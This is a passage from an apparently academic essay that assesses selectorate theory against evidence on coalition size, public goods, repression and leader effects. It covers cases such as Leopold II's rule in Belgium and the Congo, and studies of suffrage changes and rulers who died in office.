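In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the size of support coalitions directly. About 1,000 experts described the groups that sustained some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. The experts placed each coalition on a five-step scale, from about 1 percent of the population or less to more than 30 percent. A statistical model then converted their answers into scores between −3.9 and 2.9.

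Democracies averaged 1.4 and autocracies −0.6, as selectorate theorists would expect. But autocracies varied widely. Those run by a dominant party averaged 0.9 and military regimes −0.3, yet more than a tenth of the scores for military regimes were higher than the median for dominant parties. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that using regime type to estimate coalition size introduces considerable error.

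This is a partial defence against Clarke and Stone. Random error in W tends to make its estimated effect too small, and a closely related variable such as democracy can pick up some of the missing effect. W's failure in their tests may therefore reflect bad data as well as a bad theory.

The new scores also complicate the East Asian objection. China in the 2000s scored about 1.7, slightly above the median democracy. If its leaders depended on so many people, its growth is less puzzling, and it should not have been classed with North Korea in the regime data. However, Knutsen and colleagues count the groups whose support keeps a regime in place, which need not be the smallest group a particular leader must satisfy. The difference is large in democracies, because the experts rated support for democratic government itself, not for whoever was in office.

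Research with the same data supports Gallagher and Hanson's point about coalition composition. Knutsen and colleagues report from a companion study that regimes backed by urban workers expanded welfare programmes more than other regimes, and even extended coverage to other social groups. A coalition of factory workers may therefore produce different policies from an equally large coalition of landowners.

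Diversity also seems to affect whether a regime lasts. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports that, with coalition size held constant, the predicted risk of breakdown in the following year falls from about 10 percent for a regime backed by one social group to less than 4 percent for one backed by ten or more. Larger coalitions also make regimes last longer, apparently by preventing popular uprisings rather than coups.

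Selectorate theorists, by contrast, expect small coalitions to keep rulers in office. The two claims are compatible where a regime outlives its rulers, as a democracy does when its government changes. They are harder to reconcile in autocracies, where the ruler and the regime often fall together and larger coalitions are still associated with longer survival.

### What survives

Governments that have to compete for power generally provide more public goods than those that don't, and the pattern holds when researchers compare the same country in different years. The size of the effect is much less certain than the 2003 book suggested. In Melnick and colleagues' analysis, W and all the other measured variables together account for only about a fifth of the changes in public goods within countries, after worldwide trends are removed. There is even weaker evidence that competition works because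 of the number of supporters a ruler needs, since most measures of W would look much the same if elections increased public goods for some other reason.

This second doubt matters more for selectorate theory than for the choice between institutional and psychological explanations. Clarke and Stone prefer democracy to coalition size as a predictor, but both predictors are institutional. Gallagher and Hanson emphasise rival states, promotion rules and the interests of a ruler's allies, which are also mostly features of the ruler's situation.

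A more serious alternative explanation is that competitive elections improve public services by choosing better leaders, which would produce the same correlation between W and public goods. Comparing one country over time usually doesn't rule this out, because its rulers change along with its institutions. The Tanzanian study is less open to this objection because one national government distributed all the vouchers, and it still gave fewer to districts where it needed more votes.

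## Does coalition size predict repression?

Governments repress people mainly by imprisoning, torturing and killing them, and by restricting the freedoms that help them organise, such as a free press and freedom of assembly. Selectorate theorists expect rulers who need few supporters to do more of both.

The earlier worked example shows why the theory predicts more repression under small coalitions. In a selectorate of 1,000, a ruler with a coalition of 4 keeps a surplus of 48 and outsiders get 2 each. With a coalition of 20, the ruler keeps nothing and outsiders get 10 each. The ruler with the small coalition therefore loses far more if he is removed, and outsiders gain far more by removing him. He can also find people willing to use force. An officer in the coalition of 4 who loses his place for refusing an order loses private goods worth 12 in every round, while an officer in the coalition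 of 20 loses nothing. Similar incentives apply to force used for profit, as in the Congo Free State under Leopold II.

Party competition also restrains repression. Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues argue in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005) that a leader usually gains little by harshly suppressing a rival who may soon be in power and able to retaliate.

### Two ways to prevent a revolt

The basic theory covers only challengers who want to take over the existing system. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added a revolutionary who wants to replace it. In their model, people revolt when

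p(g) × (V − v(g)) > k

where g is the level of public goods, p(g) is the chance that a revolt succeeds, V is the value of life after a successful one, v(g) is the value of life under the present ruler, and k is the cost of taking part. More public goods make people more content, which reduces what they would gain from a revolt. But some public goods, such as free speech, also make a revolt more likely to succeed.

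The table applies the formulas from their numerical example, in which a country has 10,000 people and taking part costs each rebel 7.

| Public goods | Chance of success | Gain if the revolt succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 12 percent | 26.0 | 3.1 |
| 233 | 35 percent | 19.9 | 7.0 |
| 350 | 79 percent | 13.0 | 10.3 |
| 465 | 96 percent | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 550 | 99 percent | 3.5 | 3.5 |

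Revolt is worthwhile only at levels between about 233 and 465. Rulers who ignored the danger of revolt would choose a level in that range if their coalitions had between 39 and 662 members. Rulers with smaller coalitions are safe because their unhappy subjects can't organise, while those with larger coalitions are safe because their subjects could easily organise but have little to gain.

A ruler in between can prevent a revolt by cutting public goods to 233 or raising them to 465. Cutting them shrinks the economy and therefore tax revenue. But it also makes supporters depend more on private goods, so they are more afraid of losing their places in the coalition and the ruler can pay them less. In the example, rulers with coalitions smaller than 494 do better by cutting public goods, and the rest do better by raising them.

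Oil and foreign aid give a ruler more reason to cut public goods, because the ruler receives this money even if the economy shrinks. They also make revolt more tempting, because a ruler with a small coalition spends little oil money on the public and a democratic successor would spend much more.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this on 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. Their index of freedoms combined civil liberties, radios per head, general strikes, and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They counted the threat of revolution as rising if demonstrations, riots, strikes, assassination attempts and revolutions had, on balance, become more common over five years. In countries with a rising threat and the smallest coalitions, extra oil exports or aid worth 10 percent of national income lowered the index five years later by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The same increase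 had no significant effect in countries with the largest coalitions.

The results for aid fit the theory better than those for oil. According to the theory, rulers have no reason to react when the threat of revolution is falling, and aid had no significant effect in those cases. But oil's coefficient was −0.014 when the threat was falling and −0.010 when it was rising. Oil may therefore reduce freedom for reasons unrelated to revolution.

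The direct effect of coalition size is also doubtful. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that moving from the smallest coalition to the largest changes the index by more than one standard deviation. Their calculation appears to leave out a term that lets the effect vary with income. With that term included, their coefficients imply that coalition size has almost no effect in a country with an income of about $2,000 per person and no oil or aid.

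Health measures did not depend on oil and aid in the same way, which suggests that rulers can withhold freedoms without cutting health services. This fits the East Asian governments that built schools while silencing critics. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues find that when governments gain resources, they do more to prevent dissent but no more to suppress it. More money may thus help rulers stop people from organising without making the rulers more violent.

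Rulers also face threats from their own elites. In later work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and become more autocratic when elites are. Two rulers with equally large coalitions could therefore respond in opposite ways, depending on who threatens them more.

### Which parts of democracy reduce abuse

Evidence on torture and killing comes mostly from the Political Terror Scale, which academics code from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. A country scores 1 if torture is rare and nobody goes to prison for their views, 3 if political imprisonment is extensive, and 5 if terror extends to the whole population.

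Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used terror scores from 1976 to 2001 to find out which elements of democracy matter for repression. They related each of the Polity index's five components to abuse five years later, controlling for war, population and the current level of abuse. Party competition mattered most. The table shows the average terror score at each of Polity's levels of party competition.

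| Party competition | Average terror score | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 | 13 |
| Repressed | 2.98 | 952 |
| Suppressed | 3.00 | 477 |
| Factional | 3.11 | 473 |
| Transitional | 2.76 | 404 |
| Fully competitive | 1.58 | 454 |

Almost all of the improvement comes at the last step. Strong constraints on the executive help, but countries that had them without full party competition had an average abuse score of 2.77, compared with 1.51 for countries with both. Elections without either could even coincide with more abuse, as in several Latin American countries that held regular elections but restricted parties or left the president unchecked.

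This finding fits poorly with a theory about coalition size. In the original measure of W, a quarter of the points came from full party competition and the rest from features that, by this evidence, do little by themselves to reduce repression. A country's W could rise from 0 to 0.75 while its government abused citizens about as much as before. If each additional supporter gave rulers more reason to avoid repression, abuse should decline more steadily as W rises. Selectorate theorists could reply that only real party competition forces a ruler to satisfy many people, but that would mean most of the original measure did not capture coalition size.

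Wealth may also explain part of the last step, since most countries with full party competition in those years were rich. Two of the four regressions did not control for income. The other two controlled only for income residuals, a procedure that Clarke and Stone later criticised in the work on public goods, so their estimates of the effect of institutions may include effects of wealth.

Hill and Jones (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, used a harder test than statistical significance. In a large dataset, a factor can be statistically significant and still barely help identify which governments are abusive. They therefore fitted models to some of the data and checked how well the models predicted the rest. They started with a model that used only income per head and population, then measured how much each further factor improved its predictions (Political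 Violence at a Glance, *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice*, 2014). They also used random forests, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees and doesn't require the researcher to assume a straight-line relationship.

Hill and Jones found that few factors greatly improved predictions of repression. Features of the legal system did well, as did some economic and demographic factors. Democratic institutions, which researchers had studied most, predicted some kinds of repression much better than others. These results still favour explanations based on a ruler's circumstances, but courts may matter more than the number of supporters. Hill and Jones did not test rulers' personalities, so we can't tell from their ranking whether character would have predicted repression better or worse.

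### Counting the same thing twice

Hill and Jones argue that democracy predicts repression unevenly because its definition overlaps with the definitions of certain kinds of repression. A government that jails opposition candidates cannot have free party competition, so political imprisonment and low democracy scores go together almost by definition. The overlap is visible in Polity, which has categories named "repressed" and "suppressed".

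Measures of coalition size also partly measure repression. The newer version of W includes whether opposition parties are independent and can form without barriers, and a repressive government attacks these freedoms first. Torture and killing are better outcomes to test than civil liberties, which are nearly the same thing as the regime score. A government could in principle hold fair elections and still torture suspected criminals.

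### Changing standards for abuse

Even torture is hard to compare over time. Average scores for abuse hardly changed between the mid-1970s and 2010, although democracy spread. Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that monitors became stricter, because they looked harder for abuse, gained access to more places, and classified more acts as abuse. In 1999, for example, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classed as inhuman treatment might in future count as torture.

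The State Department's reports on Guatemala show how much the source material changed. The section on torture had 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. Coders recorded frequent torture in 1981, some in 1991 and frequent torture again in 2001. The change between 1991 and 2001 could reflect more torture or a more detailed report.

Fariss estimated each country's underlying respect for rights, θ, from 13 sets of scores and records. In simplified form, the chance that a country gets the worst score on one measure is

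F(α − βθ)

where F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, β shows how closely the measure follows real conduct, and α shows how strict it is. If β is 1 and both θ and α rise from 0 to 1, the chance remains 50 percent, so a real improvement disappears from the scores. Fariss let α change over time for measures based on annual reports but kept it fixed for records of mass killing, which researchers revise as new evidence appears. With this adjustment, human rights improved.

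The adjustment depends on treating mass killing and lesser abuses as signs of one underlying tendency. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov doubt this, and they doubt that standards changed. In *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, Fariss (2019) defends the original conclusion. In *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022) support part of it. They used machine learning to examine how report text translated into scores, and ran an experiment to test whether the people coding the reports had changed their standards. The scores were biased, but they found no sign that the coders were responsible, so they conclude that the bias enters when monitors gather information and write the reports.

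Stricter standards could help explain why partial democratisation seems to achieve so little. A country that opened up between 1980 and 1995 faced a tougher assessment afterwards, which would hide some of its progress. Comparing countries within the same year avoids this problem, but monitors still see more in some countries than in others, because a closed dictatorship can hide its prisons while a partly open one may let in investigators who document its abuses.

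### More murder in the middle

The sociologist Helen Fein proposed that violence peaks in partly democratic countries, an idea known as "more murder in the middle". She argued that secure autocrats have little need to kill, and full democracies have other ways to settle conflicts. In countries between the two, new freedoms let challengers organise, and frightened elites respond with force.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found this pattern when they used the overall Polity score, with abuse starting to fall at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pattern mostly disappeared when they examined the components separately. Abuse peaked at middle levels of openness in recruiting leaders, as expected, but was lowest at middle levels of competition for the top job.

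More than 100 studies have examined whether violence is more common in partly democratic regimes, without reaching agreement. Jones and Lupu (2018), in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?*, point out that most of these studies assumed a particular shape for the relationship and defined "the middle" arbitrarily. Using methods that estimate the shape from the data, they found the most consistent support for this pattern in minor civil conflict and none in repression.

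This result fits selectorate theory fairly well. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, revolt is a serious danger only at intermediate coalition sizes, but rulers with such coalitions may respond with either more freedom or less, so repression need not peak at those sizes. The fit isn't perfect, because rulers in the model always prevent revolt. Real civil conflict requires somebody to misjudge the danger, which gives psychological explanations a role even here.

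### What is left for the ruler's character

At the levels below full party competition, average terror scores range only from 2.76 to 3.15, but individual countries differ widely. Rulers' character could explain much of this variation, but so could war, poverty and foreign pressure. The Political Terror Scale understates the differences, since its worst category can include both a government that kills thousands and one that kills more than a million.

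Cruelty alone is poor evidence for a psychological explanation. On 22 July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein told a meeting of the country's leading officials that he had discovered a plot, which was probably fictional. He read out 68 names, and guards led the men away one by one. Those who remained cheered. The government later executed 22 of the 68, and Saddam distributed a film of the meeting. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith treat this as a rational way to shrink a coalition. After a purge, the survivors share the private goods among fewer people. But supporters who expect a purge will usually oppose it because any of them might be a victim, so the ruler has to act without warning.

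Cambodia under Pol Pot is harder to explain this way. In 1975, communist movements took power in Cambodia and neighbouring Laos and set up one-party states, each run by a small leadership. The new Lao government sent tens of thousands of people to camps and attacked the Hmong minority. In Cambodia, at least 1.5 million people out of a population of about 8 million died from execution, starvation and forced labour in less than four years. The killing destroyed much of the workforce and many of the party's own officials, and the government's attacks on Vietnam provoked the invasion that overthrew it. A ruler who cared mainly about survival and revenue had good reasons to use much less violence.

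A small coalition helps explain why ordinary people in Cambodia and Laos had no peaceful way to remove their rulers, but not why Cambodia's leaders killed so many more people. Pol Pot's beliefs and suspicions are one plausible reason. Another is that Laos depended heavily on Vietnam for troops and aid, so its leaders had to satisfy Vietnam, while Pol Pot did not.

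## The same people under different institutions

If incentives drive what rulers do, a person who governs with a large coalition in one place and a small one in another should behave differently in each. Few rulers have done both, so selectorate theorists rely heavily on Leopold II. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909, and from 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa, as his private property.

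### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

In Belgium, Leopold governed alongside an elected parliament. Bueno de Mesquita credits him with free trade, industrial growth, a right to strike and a huge road and railway building programme. An 1889 law that Leopold supported barred children under 12 from work and limited older children to 12 hours a day. Bueno de Mesquita also credits him with helping to extend the vote to all adult men.

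In the Congo, no voters or ministers limited Leopold. He took ivory first, then rubber as world demand grew, and built roads only where they helped get rubber to market. His private army, the Force Publique, enforced rubber quotas through forced labour. Its members earned low salaries and large commissions. According to The Globalist's *Dateline Congo* (2010), which Bueno de Mesquita adapted from one of his books, a few Europeans led the force and kidnapped Congolese men to serve as soldiers. The soldiers had to account for every bullet and earned fees for killing supposed rebels, so they cut off people's right hands, including those of women and children, as proof. As many as ten million people may have died.

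Bueno de Mesquita calls Leopold's rule of Belgium and the Congo a nearly perfect natural experiment, because one man with one upbringing ruled both countries at the same time. In his account, Leopold depended on a large coalition in Belgium and on the Force Publique in the Congo.

### Who made the Belgian reforms

The comparison works only if Leopold brought about the Belgian reforms, but he did not bring about the extension of the vote. Pirenne (1933) writes in *Geschiedenis van België. Deel 7* that Leopold at first distrusted the reform and then hoped to use it to strengthen the crown. He wanted the right to call referendums, even on laws that parliament had already passed, but parliament refused. On 11 April 1893 it also rejected universal male suffrage, and the next day the Labour Party called a general strike. Rioting spread, and the civic guard in Mons fired on a crowd of miners. On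 18 April the deputies gave every man over 25 a vote, with extra votes for fathers, property owners and the educated. The electorate grew from 137,772 to 1,370,687. The Spectator's *News of the Week* called the change "a kind of revolution", and Leopold regarded it as a setback.

This fits selectorate theory better than Bueno de Mesquita's own version does, because the theory predicts that rulers will resist enlarging the coalition. But it removes one of the main good deeds from the Belgian side of the comparison.

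Other people also shaped the labour laws. *Geen woorden maar daden* (Deferme, 2000) traces them to a commission that the government set up after a wave of strikes in March 1886. An 1896 address at the Belgian Court of Cassation credits Auguste Beernaert, the head of the government, with a considerable part in drafting them. Leopold was sceptical about labour legislation, although he cared about supplying the poor with clean water. Compulsory primary schooling, another reform that Bueno de Mesquita credits to him, became law only in 1914, five years after his death.

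Bueno de Mesquita also uses a regression of Belgian fuel consumption from 1830 to 1991 to argue that Leopold strengthened economic growth. But the published coefficients imply that growth was slower during his reign, when the logarithm of consumption rose by about 0.02 a year, compared with about 0.04 a year outside it. The significance test adds the two coefficients for Leopold, which gives the effect of his reign in the year 1 AD rather than in the nineteenth century.

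The Belgian coalition was still small when most of the reforms passed. Before 1893, about one Belgian in 44 could vote. The 1889 law protected children, whose parents mostly had no vote, by restricting employers who did. Fear of further strikes explains the law better than the number of voters does. That explanation would fit the later version of selectorate theory, in which rulers make concessions to prevent revolt.

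Leopold had also inherited his office for life, so an election could remove his ministers but not him. If the ministers and parliament made the reforms, the Belgian record shows that sharing power changes policy, but not that Leopold behaved differently because his incentives had changed. His dealings with the Catholic Party, which dominated parliament after 1894, are better evidence that his incentives affected his behaviour. Pirenne writes that Leopold needed parliament's support for his colonial plans, so he cultivated the Catholics and, to keep them on his side, temporarily gave up his plans to reorganise the army.

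### Racism, distance and rubber

Racism is the most obvious rival explanation for Leopold's brutality in the Congo. Bueno de Mesquita responds with the case of Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was of the same race as his subjects, but he abolished competitive elections, stole foreign aid on a huge scale, and left the population poorer and more exposed to torture than the African average. His record shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without racism, but it doesn't rule out that racism made a difference under Leopold. By Bueno de Mesquita's own figures, Mobutu killed hundreds of thousands of people and Leopold killed millions. Coalition size can't explain that difference, because both men relied on similarly small coalitions.

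He also argues that although most of Africa was under racist colonial rule, the Congo Free State was worse because governments at home restrained the other colonisers. The neighbouring French Congo weakens this argument, because companies with concessions from an elected French government also took hostages there to make villagers collect rubber. French politicians needed the support of many voters, but the villagers were not among those voters.

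The Belgian state's takeover in 1908 is a more useful comparison than Mobutu's rule. Bueno de Mesquita calls Belgian rule a significant improvement, and racial attitudes can hardly have changed much so quickly. However, the ruler changed along with the institutions, and within a few years cheap rubber from Asian plantations was making forced collection in the Congo less profitable.

Rubber also affected the timing of the violence. Leopold had absolute power in the Congo from 1885, but the worst abuses came in the 1890s, after the pneumatic tyre raised demand for rubber. His power allowed abuses that rubber made profitable, so the two together would have predicted the abuses better than either alone.

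Distance may also have mattered, since Leopold never visited the Congo and it is presumably easier to order cruelty that one doesn't have to see. But Mobutu lived among the people he robbed, and the officers and soldiers of the Force Publique saw their victims every day. One soldier told a Danish missionary that "they kill us if we don't bring the rubber", and that the commissioner had promised to shorten their service if they had plenty of hands. These are the clearest incentives in the case, though they applied to the soldiers rather than to Leopold.

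The Force Publique was also an odd winning coalition, because its European officers grew rich but most of its soldiers served under threat. Leopold lost the Congo because of foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament, which suggests he had depended on them all along.

Bueno de Mesquita argues that Leopold's murderous rule in the Congo comes closest to showing who he really was, because there he could choose his own institutions. This is a claim about character, since Leopold could have spent his surplus on the public but spent almost none of it that way.

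Bueno de Mesquita names Chiang Kai-shek, who ruled in China for 20 years and in Taiwan for 25, as another leader of two countries. Chiang depended on few people in both places. His government in China was notorious for corruption and ended in runaway inflation, while in Taiwan it redistributed land and the economy grew quickly. Neither his character nor the size of his coalition changed enough to explain the difference. It may have more to do with his losing a civil war and leaving behind the landlords who had supported him.

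### Assigning the institutions in a laboratory

Experimenters can place similar people under different rules, which rarely happens in history. Bausch (2014), in *An Experimental Test of Selectorate Theory*, had participants lead groups under democratic or autocratic institutions. Democratic leaders invested more in public goods, and their citizens were better off on average, while autocratic leaders earned more for themselves. Bausch also expected democracies to organise better for conflict, because their members could communicate and make full use of their skills. There was some evidence that they organised better, but they didn't win a higher percentage of conflicts.

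In a second experiment, reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2015), leaders played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group, and then stood for re-selection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to give private goods to particular people. Citizens who had backed a small-coalition leader received more private goods in later rounds than those who hadn't, but backing a large-coalition leader brought no such advantage. Small-coalition leaders also increased their own earnings over time, which Bausch takes as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions once they were secure.

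This experiment is stronger evidence than Leopold's case because the rules did not depend on the leaders' race, wealth or previous careers. But the leaders could choose only between benefits for everyone and payments to individuals, so the experiment can't test Arena and Nicoletti's suggestion about club goods. The stakes were also small, and nobody could jail a rival.

Even a laboratory doesn't remove selection if participants can replace their leader. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect one person to decide everyone's contributions. The groups reached full provision of the public good, mainly because they elected generous leaders and replaced those who failed to deliver it. In some groups, however, a bare majority exploited everyone else's contributions, as Riker's theory of coalitions would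 predict.

Fatas's *A Simple Twist of Fate* reports an experiment in which voting worked mainly by limiting how much policymakers kept for themselves. Voting against a candidate limited this more than voting for one. Citizens contributed about as much with voting as without it, so the rules improved how the benefits were shared rather than people's willingness to contribute.

### Changing who votes

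Changes in voting rights offer a test with real governments. American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, and in 2008 the economist Grant Miller used these dates to compare states before and after the change. Local spending on public health rose by about a third soon after women gained the vote, and much of the money went to door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent, or roughly 20,000 deaths a year nationwide.

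Legislators' votes also shifted almost at once, which suggests that sitting politicians were responding to the new voters. But women soon helped choose new politicians, so the later effects reflect both incentives and selection. The evidence for selectorate theory is also ambiguous, because women's suffrage roughly doubled the number of votes politicians needed while bringing in voters who may have cared more about children's health than men did. Politicians could have been responding to what the new voters wanted rather than to how many there were.

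Thomas Fujiwara studied Brazil's switch from paper ballots to electronic voting machines, which did not change who could legally vote. Paper ballots required voters to write a candidate's name or number, and many who could barely read cast invalid votes. On the machines, voters entered a number and then saw the candidate's photograph. In 1998, municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters generally used the machines, while smaller ones kept paper until 2002. Fujiwara compared municipalities just above and just below the cut-off, much as Ferraz and Finan compared towns where mayors barely won or lost.

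In his 2015 article, Fujiwara estimates that electronic voting machines in effect enfranchised about a tenth of Brazilian voters, most of them poorly educated. To measure the effect on policy, he compared states where many people lived in the larger municipalities with states where few did. The machines raised the share of state budgets spent on health care by 3.4 percentage points, which increased health spending by about a third over eight years. Less educated mothers had more prenatal visits and fewer underweight babies, but better educated mothers saw no improvement.

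The number of votes that counted rose while the selectorate stayed the same, which is close to an ideal test of coalition size. But the benefits went mainly to the people whose votes had started to count. If politicians had supplied more of a good that everyone enjoyed, educated mothers should have benefited too, unless they already used private doctors. The composition of the coalition therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as its size. The machines also influenced who won office, so we can't tell from the spending figures alone whether the same politicians changed their behaviour.

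Village elections in China changed who could remove an official while leaving the national government in place. The Communist Party had appointed village chairmen, but from the 1980s villages began to elect them, starting at different times. Monica Martinez-Bravo and her co-authors (2022) assembled almost four decades of records from more than 200 villages. After elections began, villages carried out more of the policies residents liked, such as local public goods, and did less to enforce unpopular ones, such as the one-child policy.

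Here, too, the elections could replace the chairman as well as change his incentives. Comparing villages where the appointed chairman won the first election would help separate these effects, because the same person would answer to the villagers instead of the party. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues argue that the national government allowed elections when it was too weak to supervise local officials, and took power back from the villages once it had the resources to do so.

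### The longer they stay

A ruler's incentives can also change while formal institutions stay the same. Melnick and colleagues argue that this happens as leaders learn which supporters they can trust. In the original theory, a new ruler learns this immediately after taking office. In their version, it takes years because supporters try to seem loyal and the leader reassures each of them until dismissing them. Fidel Castro, for instance, lost or removed two of his 21 original ministers within a year and four more the following year.

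Suppose a leader trusts a proportion a of possible supporters and each year has a probability q of detecting any particular supporter who is not among them. After t years, the chance that a supporter who is still in the coalition will lose that place in the coming year is

q(1 − a)(1 − q)ᵗ / [a + (1 − a)(1 − q)ᵗ]

If a and q are both 0.5, the chance is 25 percent in the first year, 17 percent in the second, 10 percent in the third and 3 percent in the fifth. Supporters who have lasted that long expect to keep receiving rewards, so the leader can give them less now. They also have more reason to put down a revolt. Other citizens know this and are less likely to rebel, so the leader has less need to appease them with public goods. Total rewards fall, and private goods make up a larger share of them.

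The table shows what Melnick and colleagues' estimates imply. Each benefit is on a scale from 0 to 1, so total rewards range from 0 to 3.

| Outcome | Coalition size rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Leader goes from first to tenth year |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | +0.33 | −0.04 |
| Public goods | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| Freedom of assembly | +0.27 | −0.04 |
| Private goods as a share of public and private goods | −0.04 | +0.02 |

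Institutions have the larger effect in every row, but time in office has almost half as much effect on the private share as coalition size does. Torture and restrictions on the press also increase with time in office. The study measures private goods by corruption throughout the public sector, so its evidence that supporters get a larger share is more direct than its evidence that leaders enrich themselves.

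Most of these estimates compare different leaders of the same country. If looters survive longer than public-spirited leaders, long-serving leaders will look worse even if no individual leader changes. Melnick and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, comparing each leader only with the same leader in other years. Freedom of assembly still declined and torture still increased. The other results were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the average leader lasts only about four years. Spending on health, education and defence also showed no significant decline. The evidence that individual leaders become more repressive is therefore better than the evidence that they provide fewer services.

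Melnick and colleagues considered two other explanations. A new leader might start with more supporters than necessary and shed some later, but the researchers controlled for coalition size as well as their data allowed. Supporters might also gradually discover how competent a leader is. The researchers found no support for this when they used economic growth under each leader as a sign of competence.

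These comparisons did not test whether office corrupts character, as the theory of hubris syndrome holds. Such corruption would also make a ruler's conduct gradually worse, even if the coalition did not change. In Bausch's experiment, leaders with small coalitions took more over time, but a laboratory session is too short for a lasting change of personality. They may instead have learned how to play or responded to a passing feeling of power.

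A stronger test would use cases in which supporters' security does not rise with the leader's years in power. A long-serving deputy who inherits a familiar coalition already knows whom to trust, so under Melnick and colleagues' explanation, the deputy should offer supporters less from the start than an outsider would. If holding the top office corrupts leaders, the damage should take as long to appear in the deputy as in anyone else. An established ruler who has to replace most of the inner circle should have to offer more again, as Zeilberger's model of purges implies. A ruler corrupted by office would have no reason to become more generous, except to survive.

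Terminal illness offers another test. Once supporters learn that a ruler is dying, they can no longer count on future rewards. Bueno de Mesquita observes that both Leopold and Mobutu lost the Congo after news of a terminal illness spread. If rulers give supporters less over time because supporters have become confident about the future, a ruler known to be dying should have to offer more to keep them, even after decades in power. If rulers give less because power has corrupted their character, the diagnosis alone should not reverse the decline. A dying ruler may also want to be remembered well, so researchers would need to compare many such rulers before and after the news became public.

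## Different rulers under the same institutions

If a ruler's character matters, a country's fortunes should change when a new ruler takes over under the same institutions. Most research looks at economic growth, because nearly every country publishes figures for it. Growth is a demanding test, since rulers can fill prisons or build schools long before they affect the whole economy. But growth also varies a lot over time. According to *National Leadership and Economic Growth*, a country's growth in one decade has a correlation of only 0.3 with its growth in the next, and slow-moving features such as geography can't explain such swings.

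Simply comparing growth before and after a change of ruler would be misleading, because rulers don't usually lose office at random. A recession can lead to a president's election defeat or a coup, and the economy may then recover no matter who takes over.

### When rulers die in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying rulers who died in office. Of the 1,108 leaders who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 did so. Jones and Olken excluded 28 assassinations, since assassins may be reacting to events in the country. That left 77 deaths from illnesses or accidents, such as heart attacks, cancer and air crashes. They used 57 of these, because the others lacked adequate growth data or followed too closely on another leader's death. Such deaths should be no more likely in a recession than in a boom, and growth in the previous year did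 not predict them. The leaders who died were about eight years older than the typical leader but otherwise similar.

Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before each ruler's death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They adjusted for each country's usual growth and for worldwide booms and slumps. The average change was close to zero, as one would expect if some of the dead rulers had been good for growth and others bad. The test of whether rulers affect growth is therefore whether the changes were unusually large in either direction.

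Suppose that growth varies randomly by σ from year to year, that rulers' contributions to growth have a standard deviation of θ, and that a successor is no more like the dead ruler than anyone else is. Over periods of T years, the variance of the change is

2σ²/T + 2θ²

In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points. With T = 5, chance alone gives a variance of 14.4, so a typical change would be 3.8 points even if all rulers were the same. The variance around the deaths was about 1.31 times as large, or 18.9, which makes θ about 1.5. A ruler who is one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true figure is higher.

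This is a large effect on an economy, but it raises the typical change after a death only from 3.8 to 4.3 points, so it is hard to detect with 57 deaths. If rulers made no difference, the main test would give a result this strong about 6 percent of the time. For a second test, which ranks each change against others in the same country's history, the figure is about 2 percent. When Jones and Olken treated the deaths as if they had happened five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

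The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats, the variance was 1.62 times what chance would produce, which implies a θ of 2.1. For the 22 democratic leaders, it was no larger than chance would produce. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in countries without political parties, although only nine of the deaths occurred there. This pattern fits selectorate theory's account of the surplus, because a ruler with no party or legislature to satisfy should have the most freedom to choose.

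However, the result for democracies is ambiguous. Constraints may stop democratic leaders from affecting growth, or elections and parties may choose similar leaders. If a leader died and an equally good one took over, growth would not change, even if both leaders did a great deal for it.

Institutions also sometimes change when an autocrat dies. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But his successor, Joaquim Chissano, also introduced multi-party democracy and made peace with the country's rebels. Some of the improvement may have come from the new institutions, and Jones and Olken's method counts that part as an effect of the change of ruler. Crediting Chissano for it is reasonable if he could have kept the old system, but less so if war and bankruptcy left him little choice.

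The deaths also help test whether rulers become worse in office. If power corrupts them, growth should improve most after the death of a long-serving ruler. Melnick and colleagues' explanation, that supporters gradually become secure and easier to satisfy, also implies some improvement under a new ruler. Jones and Olken found that a ruler's time in office did not predict how growth changed after his death. But growth may be a poor measure of the damage, since Melnick and colleagues' clearest evidence of decline concerned torture and freedom of assembly.

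Jones and Olken also looked for changes in policy. Inflation changed after autocrats died, but there was no clear change in trade or armed conflict, and the evidence on government spending was mixed. The deaths therefore provide little evidence on whether new rulers spend the surplus differently. They also don't support the claim that a leader's personality affects war, although wars are too rare for 57 deaths to rule it out.

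### Educated rulers

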